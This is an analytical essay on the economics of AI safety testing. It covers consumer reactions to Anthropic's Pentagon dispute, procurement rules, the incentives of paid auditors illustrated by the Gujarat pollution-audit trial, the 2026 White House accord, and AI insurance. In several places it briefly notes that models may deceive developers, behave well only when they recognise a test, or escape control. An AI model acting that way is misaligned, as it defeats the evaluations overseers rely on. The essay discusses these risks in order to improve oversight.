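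On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a broader law from 2018. The majority held that a product can be a supply-chain risk if anyone, even with good intentions, might manipulate it so that it stops working when the military needs it. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training whenever it makes a new version.

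This reasoning could affect any developer that keeps control of its model for safety. OpenAI's agreement lets the company keep full discretion over its safety filters, which it can update while the military is using the models. The majority said the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, so OpenAI has little risk of being excluded while it accepts the same term. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not openly stated restrictions.

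On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

### What consumers did

Consumers reacted within a day. Lee (2026), an analyst at the app-data company Sensor Tower, used the company's estimates in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. The figures below are for the United States.

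| Measure | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, February 28 | +295% | the day before |
| ChatGPT uninstalls, February 28 to March 3 | +200% | daily average over the previous 30 days |
| ChatGPT downloads, February 28 | −13% | the day before |
| ChatGPT daily users, February 28 | −13% | the day before |
| ChatGPT daily users, March 1 | −2% | the previous week |
| Claude downloads, February 27 | +37% | the day before |
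| Claude downloads, February 28 | +51% | the day before |

The 295 percent figure attracted the most attention, but it compares uninstalls on one day with the day before. Lee's baseline is an average daily change of 9 percent over the previous month. That figure probably averages large ups and downs, because steady 9 percent growth would have multiplied daily uninstalls thirteenfold in 30 days. The comparison with the 30-day average is more useful, and implies that people deleted ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate for four days. Uninstalls were still rising on March 3, the last day in Lee's data.

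Some of the other changes look smaller in context. ChatGPT's downloads had risen 14 percent on Friday, so Saturday's 13 percent fall only brought them back to about Thursday's level. Daily users fell on a weekend, when many people don't need ChatGPT for work or school, and were just 2 percent below the previous week. On Monday, worldwide daily users rose 3 percent.

A large jump in uninstalls can involve a small share of users, because hardly anyone deletes an app on a normal day. Suppose an app has 100 million users and 0.1 percent of them, or 100,000 people, delete it each day. An increase of 295 percent brings that to 395,000, still less than 0.4 percent of users. If deletions average three times the normal number for four days, the app loses an extra 800,000 people, or 0.8 percent. Some of them may reinstall it or continue to use the website, and deleting an app does not by itself cancel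 a subscription.

The same 800,000 people would matter far more to a small rival. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. If all 800,000 moved to an app of Claude's size, its audience would grow by 48 percent. A boycott too small to worry the leading company could therefore be very valuable to a competitor that consumers consider safer.

Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on February 28, passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time two days later, and was still in first place on March 3. App Store rank mostly reflects how fast people are downloading an app, so the top app can have far fewer users than the one below it. But some of the new users paid, and Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28 percent on February 27 and by another 25 percent the next day. Lee's figures cover too short a period to show how many of these subscribers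 stayed.

### Opposite reactions to one refusal

Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer through its refusal but gained many others, most likely because the limits restricted only the Pentagon. A person who uses Claude to plan a holiday gives up nothing when Anthropic refuses to let it control weapons, and may feel safer. For the Pentagon, the limits made the product less flexible. Some business customers similarly resisted Anthropic's 30-day storage rule because it applied to their own data. Safeguards are probably easier to sell to people whose own use they don't limit.

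It is difficult to say whether Anthropic gained more revenue than it lost. Matching the $200 million contract would take about 830,000 people subscribing at $20 a month for a year. But Anthropic told the appeals court in March that the designation could lead to cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and Reuters reports that the company claims to have lost billions. Each billion would take another 4.2 million subscribers for a year. Anthropic had reason to choose a high estimate, because it was trying to persuade judges that it had suffered serious harm. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid Anthropic rose quickly in March, which suggests that the designation did not drive ordinary companies away.

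Anthropic still regards its relations with the government as a commercial risk. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that, in the prospectus for its share sale, the company warns of lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation.

### Was it about safety?

Anthropic's advertising had already made Claude much more popular before the dispute. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and had been in the top ten ever since. Lee's account differs slightly, with Claude climbing more than 20 places in the six days before it reached first, but in both accounts it was rising before Hegseth's deadline. New products also helped.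 Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* mentions several recent launches for businesses, and Anthropic had introduced a feature that let people import their saved memories from another assistant.

None of this explains why Claude's downloads doubled in two days at the end of the month. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose 9 percent at about the same time, compared with a usual daily rise of 2 percent. General interest in AI apps may account for a gain of that size, but Claude's was many times larger. The advertisements probably brought Claude close enough to the top for the dispute to move it into first place.

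People may also have been reacting to politics. Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and Axios found social media users citing OpenAI president Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump group as a reason to leave ChatGPT. Someone who switched for that reason might have done so regardless of the two companies' positions on autonomous weapons.

The dispute concerned the uses Anthropic refused to allow, not how long either company tested its models. Anthropic refused publicly, so customers could see the refusal and its consequences, but they can't observe a month of extra testing in the same way. The closest connection to testing is Amodei's argument that models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive, quoted in OpenAI's contract, requires rigorous testing of autonomous systems in realistic conditions before the military deploys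 them.

The case is good evidence that consumers will reward a developer for a visible and costly stand, at least for a few days, but weak evidence that they would pay for longer testing. To get the same reaction to a safety test, a developer would have to make the test equally easy to notice, perhaps by publicly delaying a popular product and explaining the results.

### What other public buyers require

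Many governments write testing and documentation into their purchasing rules. In April 2025 the White House budget office, in memorandum M-25-21, told US agencies to test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects in writing before using it. The term covers systems that largely determine decisions about people's rights or safety. Agencies can waive the requirements case by case, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. Where the requirements apply, a seller who supplies good test records saves the agency work.

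Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts systems into four levels by their likely effect on people. Higher levels require more outside review and documentation. When a department buys a proprietary system, it has to keep the right to examine and test it, so a developer that refuses such access can't make the sale.

European public buyers can use model contract clauses, prepared with the European Commission's support, that require sellers to manage risks, keep records and provide technical documentation. The clauses are voluntary. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could not have taken the same form in Europe. But the EU's AI Act does not apply to defence, so a European army that wants tested AI has to require testing in its own contracts.

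Rules like these usually set a minimum. Once a seller has met it, further testing brings no advantage unless the buyer gives credit for it when comparing bids. In a hypothetical tender, price counts for 60 points, evidence of testing for 10, and other criteria, on which the bidders score equally, for 30. The lowest bid gets all 60 price points, and a higher bid gets 60 times the lowest price divided by its own price. If one developer bids $9 million and another bids $10 million, the second gets 54 points for price, six fewer than the first. It draws level if its evidence of testing earns nine points and its rival's earns three. The points for testing would then be worth about $1 million to the more careful developer. If the tender only required bidders to meet a minimum standard of testing, both would pass and the cheaper bid would win.

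## Whether paid audits tell buyers anything

A government buyer that gives points for testing has to trust evidence that the bidders write themselves, and few buyers have the staff to check it. An outside audit could help, but the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor.

### Six steps from a claim to a sale

Suppose a developer claims that its coding assistant won't help strangers break into computer networks. Before a buyer can rely on that claim, someone has to write a standard, perhaps that the assistant may complete no more than 1% of a fixed set of break-in tasks. The developer has to give an auditor access to the version that customers will use. The auditor then has to test it and publish an opinion on whether it meets the standard, along with the scope and date of the work. Finally, an unfavorable opinion has to have consequences for the developer, such as a lost contract or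 a blocked release.

An audit can fail to inform buyers at any of these points. Without a common standard, one auditor may set a thousand difficult tasks and another ten easy ones, and both will report a pass. An auditor with access only to a specially filtered version of the system learns little about the version customers will get, and an auditor who runs no tests can only repeat the developer's documents. Thorough test results without a clear opinion are of little use to the executives in Yen's survey who had no time to research new tools.

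Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and post a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in "Null Compliance" (2024), had 155 student investigators check 391 employers and found only 18 posted audits. Because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, a job applicant can't tell whether a missing audit means that the employer broke the law, has no such tool, or withheld a result its lawyers disliked.

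According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), manufacturers in the Indian state of Gujarat complained that pollution audits were useless because the state's pollution board had never acted on the reports. In 2010 the Gujarat High Court kept the audits and ordered the board to act on them.

### How accurate an audit has to be

Even a complete audit can be too inaccurate to make testing profitable. The earlier assistant is worth $120 a month to buyers if its maker tested it thoroughly and $100 if not. Testing adds $15 to the monthly cost of serving each customer, and buyers initially believe that half the sellers test. Suppose an audit gives the right answer with probability a, whether or not the seller tested, and buyers see every result.

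After a pass, buyers will pay 100 + 20a dollars, and after a fail 100 + 20(1 − a). The seller who tests is also more likely to pass, by 2a − 1. On average, testing therefore brings in this many extra dollars per customer:

20(2a − 1)²

An audit that is right 80 percent of the time adds only $7.20, and one that is right 90 percent of the time adds $12.80, so neither covers the $15. The audit has to be right more than 93 percent of the time for careful sellers to come out ahead, even before they pay the auditor. Errors lower what buyers will pay for a pass and also give a seller who skipped the tests a better chance of getting one.

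### Good procedures and safe models

Many certificates that AI companies display concern the company's management practices. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, requires an organization to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. A certifier checks that the organization meets these requirements, usually returns each year for a shorter visit and repeats the full audit after three years.

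Imagine a company that tests every model for hacking ability, records the results and requires a named executive to approve each release. Its new model turns out to be very good at hacking, and the executive approves it anyway, as company policy allows. Another company keeps almost no records but sells a model too weak to hack anything. A test of the models' abilities would flag only the first company's model, while an audit of management would probably fault only the second company.

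Buyers can have good reasons to want either a test of the model or a certificate of the developer's management practices. A test applies to one version of a model and can be out of date after the next update, so a customer signing a long contract that covers models not yet trained may learn more from how the developer makes decisions. But a management certificate is poor evidence for a hospital that wants to know how often the current model invents a dosage.

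Some newer products combine a review of a company's controls with technical tests. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, describes a joint offering from the American accountants' professional body and the company AIUC. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of controls over matters such as security, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes technical tests of AI agents and repeats them every quarter. Repeating the tests makes the result less likely to be out of date, but a test of a customer-service agent doesn't establish whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

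### When the audited company chooses

A developer that picks its own auditor can switch to another after a bad report. Even without a bribe, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose next year's contract if its opinion is harsh. It may also hope to sell the developer other services, and a reputation for leniency can attract new clients.

Credit ratings offer some evidence of the problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

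Choice also lets sellers try again. In the example above, when an audit is right 95 percent of the time, the reward for testing is $16.20 per customer, enough to cover the cost of the tests. But if sellers can quietly commission five such audits and show only the best result, a seller who skipped the tests has a 23 percent chance of passing at least once, assuming the auditors' errors are independent. The reward for testing then falls to about $12.60, and sellers do better by skipping the tests.

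### The trial in Gujarat

Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases.

The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed qualified members and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for false reports. But the plants chose their own auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480). A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

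The researchers changed the audit system in 2009 and 2010 for a randomly chosen half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They assigned each plant in that half an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

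| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Airborne-particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne-particle readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported 93 percent of plants within the limit for airborne particles, but the rechecks found 59 percent above it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, although the 39 percent in the table shows that some auditors were still making up readings within the limit.

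Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations when it was assigned at random than when the plant hired it, so the result didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants discharged cleaner waste water. These plants risked the harshest penalties, which the pollution board kept for readings far above the limit. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings shrinks the average effect to 0.11 standard deviations, so a few very dirty plants account for much of the reduction.

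Each plant in the reformed group got all the reforms, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Pay may have mattered, since the pollution that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. Random assignment would do little good if the fee didn't cover the work, and if no one rechecked their readings, auditors could take a higher fee without doing better audits.

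More inspection did not have the same effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by the same researchers, describes a parallel experiment that raised government visits from roughly two to four a year. The board cited more of these plants for violations, but in the preliminary results their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still remained between a visit and a penalty.

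### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat trial is strong evidence that an auditor's honesty depends on who chooses it, who pays it and whether anyone repeats its work. These factors aren't specific to pollution audits. Before the reform, Gujarat's auditors already had qualifications, certificates and compulsory rotation, but they still misreported more than a quarter of readings.

The size of the effect in the pollution audit trial probably doesn't carry over to AI audits. A pollution reading has a unit and a legal limit, and another engineer with the same equipment should get a similar number. AI evaluators often disagree about what to measure, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The trial also had more than 30 audit firms working each year. If only three or four organizations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, assigning them at random still prevents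 developers from choosing a lenient auditor, but it doesn't create much competition to be accurate.

Rechecks might be easier for AI. A river or a boiler changes between visits, while a developer can preserve a model exactly as it was on the day of the audit. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version months later. But the developer would have to grant access twice, and to people it did not choose.

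The more serious difference is that a regulator with the power to shut plants down read the Gujarat reports, while customers had no need to care how clean a textile mill was. The trial therefore supports the view that honest audits strengthen enforcement, but it doesn't show that they bring in customers, which a market reward for AI safety would require.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for frontier models:

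1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and guard against models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
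4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new legal requirements and contains no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), Robles reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. The text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), Stan reports that when the administration's AI task force began work in October, it told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility.

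The companies had no deadlines until December 3. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31. They will also announce by then how they plan to introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

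The deadline for hiring the auditors falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards for the controls. An auditor that helps write those standards in January will later be checking its own work. The board committees may also meet before an auditor has had time to find anything.

The external assessment also covers only whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. If a developer plans to release a model after three days of tests, an auditor could confirm that it ran them. The four layers don't require the auditor to judge whether three days were enough, or the company to show customers the report. The accord may still lead boards to discover problems they would otherwise have missed. But all six signatories will have an auditor, so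 customers learn almost nothing about a developer from the mere fact that it has one.

According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. That need is a reason to publish more than the accord requires. A company that expects a good report gains from releasing it, and if several do, buyers may begin to draw conclusions about the companies that don't. This depends partly on how many buyers ask for the reports. Gan's objection, that audits leave developers free to race, would apply even if every report were public.

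### Auditors on their own profession

Some of the sharpest criticism of the accord comes from people who audit technology companies. Desai objects that it calls for independent assessments without saying who is qualified to make them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, tests only what falls within it and issues a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system.

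Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect the public, as well as protecting careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Akerlof's problem applies to auditors too, because if developers get the same credit for any audit, the cheapest auditor wins the business. Gujarat's 24,000-rupee audits are an example of what this competition can produce.

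Both firms would profit from such rules. Schellman sells the accredited assessments that Desai recommends, as her article discloses, and it issued the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that Anthropic announced in January 2025. Strict entry requirements can keep out cheap, capable auditors as well as bad ones. For example, a small research group that is very good at making models misbehave may have no accreditation and no staff to apply for it. Desai partly answers this by accepting that the work needs technical evaluators as well as assurance professionals, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. She also warns that an expensive process could exclude smaller developers.

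A defender of the accord could reply that the methods are changing too quickly to fix in a rulebook. That seems right about particular tests, many of which are out of date within a year. The reply is weaker on independence, because rules against auditing one's own work don't need to change with each new model.

The auditors' interest most affects what they leave out. Desai's main remedies would all help by regulating auditors' competence and conduct, but none would stop the developer from choosing and paying its auditor. Gujarat's experience suggests that this arrangement most needs to change.

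### Who examines frontier models now

Most outside examinations of frontier models test what a model can do or how it behaves, and specialist groups carry them out. METR, a nonprofit, studies how well models work on their own and whether they could escape control. Apollo Research checks whether models deceive their users or developers. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for the British government.

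The US government has its own testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consulting firm EY reports that several leading developers signed voluntary agreements in May 2026 to give the center access to their models before release. A later executive order made such reviews a formal option.

Access varies in depth as well as in length. A tester who can only send prompts and read answers may not notice that a model is behaving well because it has recognized the test. For its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR could also read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. METR had to take most of those answers on trust. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report before publication because METR had received confidential information. METR disclosed this requirement, so readers could take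 it into account.

METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Taking no fee removes one source of conflict of interest, but a developer can still decline to invite an evaluator back. An organization whose influence depends on seeing new models early may worry about losing access as much as a paid auditor worries about losing a client.

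Buyers may distrust a test result even when the evaluator is independent of developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. A sceptical buyer may discount a result because of such ties, even if the result is correct. Government testers have a similar problem. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials recently asked staff at the American center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office. A customer might reasonably wonder whether the center would treat a company on bad terms with the administration the same as one on good terms.

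Buyers usually read about this work in a few paragraphs of the document that a developer publishes with a new model. METR and the British institute also publish reports, but these don't cover every model or follow a common format. Developers and auditors seldom disclose what examining a frontier model costs, and most published estimates are for individual tests.

Qualified auditors seem to be in short supply. The European Union's code of practice expects developers of the most capable models to use qualified independent evaluators in many cases, but excuses a developer that has searched early and found none. Testers were already complaining in July that they had days for testing where they used to have weeks. Good auditors will probably remain hard to find as six large companies hire them by the same December 31 deadline.

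### Who should check the auditors

Proposals for a better system differ mainly in which part of the relationship between developer and auditor they would change.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO certification | The developer | The developer | An accreditation body |
| Oversight board, as for company accounts | A committee of the developer's board | The developer | The oversight board |
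| Licensed private regulators | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The government |
| Gujarat's trial | A random draw | A common pool | Independent engineers |
| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | Legislators and courts |

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, in "Outsider Oversight" (2022), propose accrediting AI auditors and creating a national body to oversee them. They also want protected access for auditors who have no contract with the company, such as journalists and academic researchers. The developer can't dismiss these auditors because it didn't hire them, but they rarely see its internal records.

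American financial auditing provides a model for the oversight board. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Public companies still pay their own auditors. A similar board for AI would catch some bad work after the fact, but auditors would still have an incentive to please their clients.

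In "Regulatory Markets" (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that a government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy the services of one. Competition among regulators should produce better methods than the government would devise itself. It could also make regulators lenient, since developers choose their own, so the government would have to revoke the licence of any regulator that is too lenient. That is workable for frequent harms such as wrong medical advice. If the harm is a rare catastrophe, the government may not learn that a regulator was too lenient until after the catastrophe.

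Assigning auditors at random directly addresses the conflict of interest, and at least one government has kept the practice after a trial. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's pollution board reformed its system in 2015, following the trial, and now requires random assignment. For AI, a body funded by a levy on developers could choose auditors at random, pay them a fixed fee and have someone else repeat part of their work. Developers would object to showing their secrets to a firm they did not choose, perhaps one that also works for a rival. Strict confidentiality rules could reduce that worry. Developers could also be allowed to veto an auditor with a specific conflict, but a general right of refusal would let them shop for auditors again.

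Rechecks would probably be the easiest of these changes to introduce, because a developer could keep its auditor and let a second one repeat a random sample of the tests. Duflo and colleagues warn that rechecks alone give weak incentives if a lenient auditor can still expect more business. Rechecks would work better if the results were public and buyers could see which auditors' findings had been confirmed.

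### Whether a pass brings in sales

Nobody appears to have shown that passing an audit brought an AI developer more sales. Anthropic's growth doesn't show this either, because the company had its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by January 2025, when few businesses using Ramp paid for its products, and its fastest gains came more than a year later with better coding models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also obtained certificates for some of their AI services, and a credential that most large sellers hold can't explain why a customer chose one of them over another.

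A paid audit may prevent lost sales, because some companies won't sign with a software supplier that can't produce a SOC 2 report. A start-up's first report can therefore give it access to many new customers. If a customer only checks that a report exists, the quality of the auditor makes no difference to the sale.

Studies of other certificates have mixed results. David Levine and Michael Toffel's "Quality Management and Job Quality" (2010) compared nearly a thousand Californian companies and found that those with the quality-management certificate ISO 9001 survived longer and had faster sales growth than similar companies without it. The study matched the companies carefully, but a firm that expects to grow may be more likely to seek a certificate.

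In "Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications" (2011), Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that charged the sites it certified, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe did too little to keep them out. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping more than a thousand of the yearly reviews it had promised.

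Restaurant hygiene is a more encouraging case. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display inspection grades in their windows in 1998, and Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in "The Effect of Information on Product Quality" (2003) that customers' spending became more sensitive to hygiene. Public inspectors gave the grades, everyone could understand them, and diners who saw a low grade could easily eat elsewhere. Diners may also have heeded the grades because their own health was at risk.

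AI audits share few of these features. The accord won't be a good test of their commercial value either, because the six companies are due to hire their auditors by the same date and none has to publish its auditor's findings.

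## Insurers, courts and investors

An insurer has a better reason than most buyers to read an audit closely, because it pays the claims if the audit is wrong. It also charges premiums in advance, so a company pays now for the risk of an accident that may never happen. Courts and investors can have a similar effect. A company that expects lawsuits has to set money aside or buy insurance, and one that investors consider risky gets less for its shares and pays more to borrow.

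### How a premium can reward testing

Suppose a company runs its customer service on an AI agent. Without thorough testing, the agent has a 4 percent chance each year of causing a $5 million claim. Testing costs $90,000 a year and cuts the chance to 2 percent. An insurer charges 1.5 times its expected claims to cover expenses, profit and bad years. If it charges everyone the same price, it sets that price by assuming that half its customers test.

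| | Yearly cost of the risk without testing | With testing | Saving from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance (expected loss) | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| One price for everyone | $225,000 | $225,000 | $0 |
| Discount for tested agents | $300,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

Without insurance, the company gains $10,000 by testing. A policy that costs every company the same removes that reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Careful companies also pay $75,000 more than their own risk justifies, so some of them will drop the cover. With the discount, the company gains $60,000 by testing.

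A discount could also benefit the developer. If 500 deployers each saved $150,000 a year because the underlying model had passed an extra month of tests, they would save $75 million a year in total. The developer in the opening example needed a little over $50 million in extra sales to make that month worthwhile, so it would have to recover about two-thirds of the saving through higher fees. If it recovered only half, it would still release early.

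To set the discount, the insurer has to know how often claims occur, how large they are and whether agents that pass the test cause fewer of them. Distinguishing a 2 percent claim rate from a 4 percent one would take a year's records from about 1,140 tested agents and as many untested ones. A large insurer could collect those records, but the models may have changed several times by then. The insurer doesn't need to know whether the test itself prevents accidents. If careful companies are more likely to get tested, tested agents will cause fewer claims, and the discount will be accurate even if the test has no effect.

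Insurers' existing questions about cybersecurity may not help them much in assessing AI risk. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, claims that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92 percent of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

### Exclusions and specialist cover

Many business insurance policies were written before insurers considered AI and don't mention it. Insurers call this "silent AI". A think-tank report warns that the omission could lead to disputed claims under cyber, professional and third-party cover (described in Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

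American insurers have mostly responded to AI by excluding it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most customers hadn't checked theirs. By contrast, some British insurers now state explicitly that their main commercial policies cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

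An exclusion puts the whole risk back on the deployer, which should make it more careful. But a deployer that doesn't know it has lost its cover will behave as if it were still insured. A blanket exclusion also treats a well-tested agent the same as an untested one, so deployers can't earn a discount by testing. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover. AI already drafts marketing material and screens job applicants, so it will have played some part in the events behind many ordinary claims.

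Specialist policies come closer to rewarding tests. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy designed by the Canadian start-up Armilla, which assesses a system before covering it. This initial test provides the baseline needed to show that the system has become worse. If a chatbot that at first answered 95 percent of questions correctly later answered only 85 percent correctly, the policy could pay for the resulting losses.

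AIUC goes further and ties insurance to its own standard, AIUC-1, whose quarterly tests of AI agents are part of the joint offering that Desai described. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs insured its agents this way in early 2026. An insurer that relies on a certificate loses money if the certifier is lenient, so it has a motive for strictness that a developer paying for its own audit lacks. The motive is weaker if one company earns the certification fee and another pays the claims. No insurer appears to have published figures showing how much less it pays out on tested systems, so outsiders can't tell whether the discounts reflect real differences in safety.

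### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

An insurer with 1,000 of the tested customers above would expect 20 claims a year, costing $100 million, and would collect $150 million in premiums. If accidents happen independently, claims would exceed premiums in about one year in a hundred.

Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same underlying model and the 2 percent risk comes from a fault that would affect them all at once. The average yearly loss is still $100 million, but in a year when the fault occurs, the insurer owes $5 billion, 33 times what it collected. Tomei and colleagues warn that shared models could cause this kind of cascading failure. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

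The rarity of disasters also makes insurance harder to price. To tell whether a test halves the risk of a disaster that strikes a company once in a thousand years, an insurer would need about 47,000 years of company records with the test and as many without it, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. An insurer might still use expert estimates, but if two experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten, so will the premiums based on them.

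Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, which pass extreme losses on to investors. The investors earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The bond has to define the disaster, and the definition may not match the losses. For example, a bond triggered by a 12-hour cloud outage would pay nothing if a faulty model gave bad medical advice for a month.

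The operator of each American nuclear plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that covers, all operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings total coverage to roughly $16 billion. Because each would pay for the others' mistakes, they have reason to watch one another, and they have run a joint inspection body since the Three Mile Island accident. A similar fund could give AI developers a reason to care about their rivals' testing. But the nuclear scheme caps what operators owe, so the public bears losses above the cap unless Congress decides otherwise.

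### Who has paid for AI harm

Insurers can only price harm that somebody has to pay for, and courts largely decide who that is.

| Case | Harm alleged | Who bore the cost | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors against Anthropic, settled 2025 | Copying pirated books | Developer | $1.5 billion |
| Benavides against Tesla, verdict 2025 | A death and a serious injury in a crash with Autopilot on | Maker of the car and its software | About $243 million |
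| Privacy claims against Clearview AI, settled 2025 | Collecting photographs of faces without consent | Developer | 23 percent of the company |
| Deloitte's report for the Australian government, 2025 | Invented references | Deployer | Part of a A$440,000 fee |
| Families against Character.AI and Google, settled 2026 | Suicide and other harm to young users | Developer and Google | Confidential |

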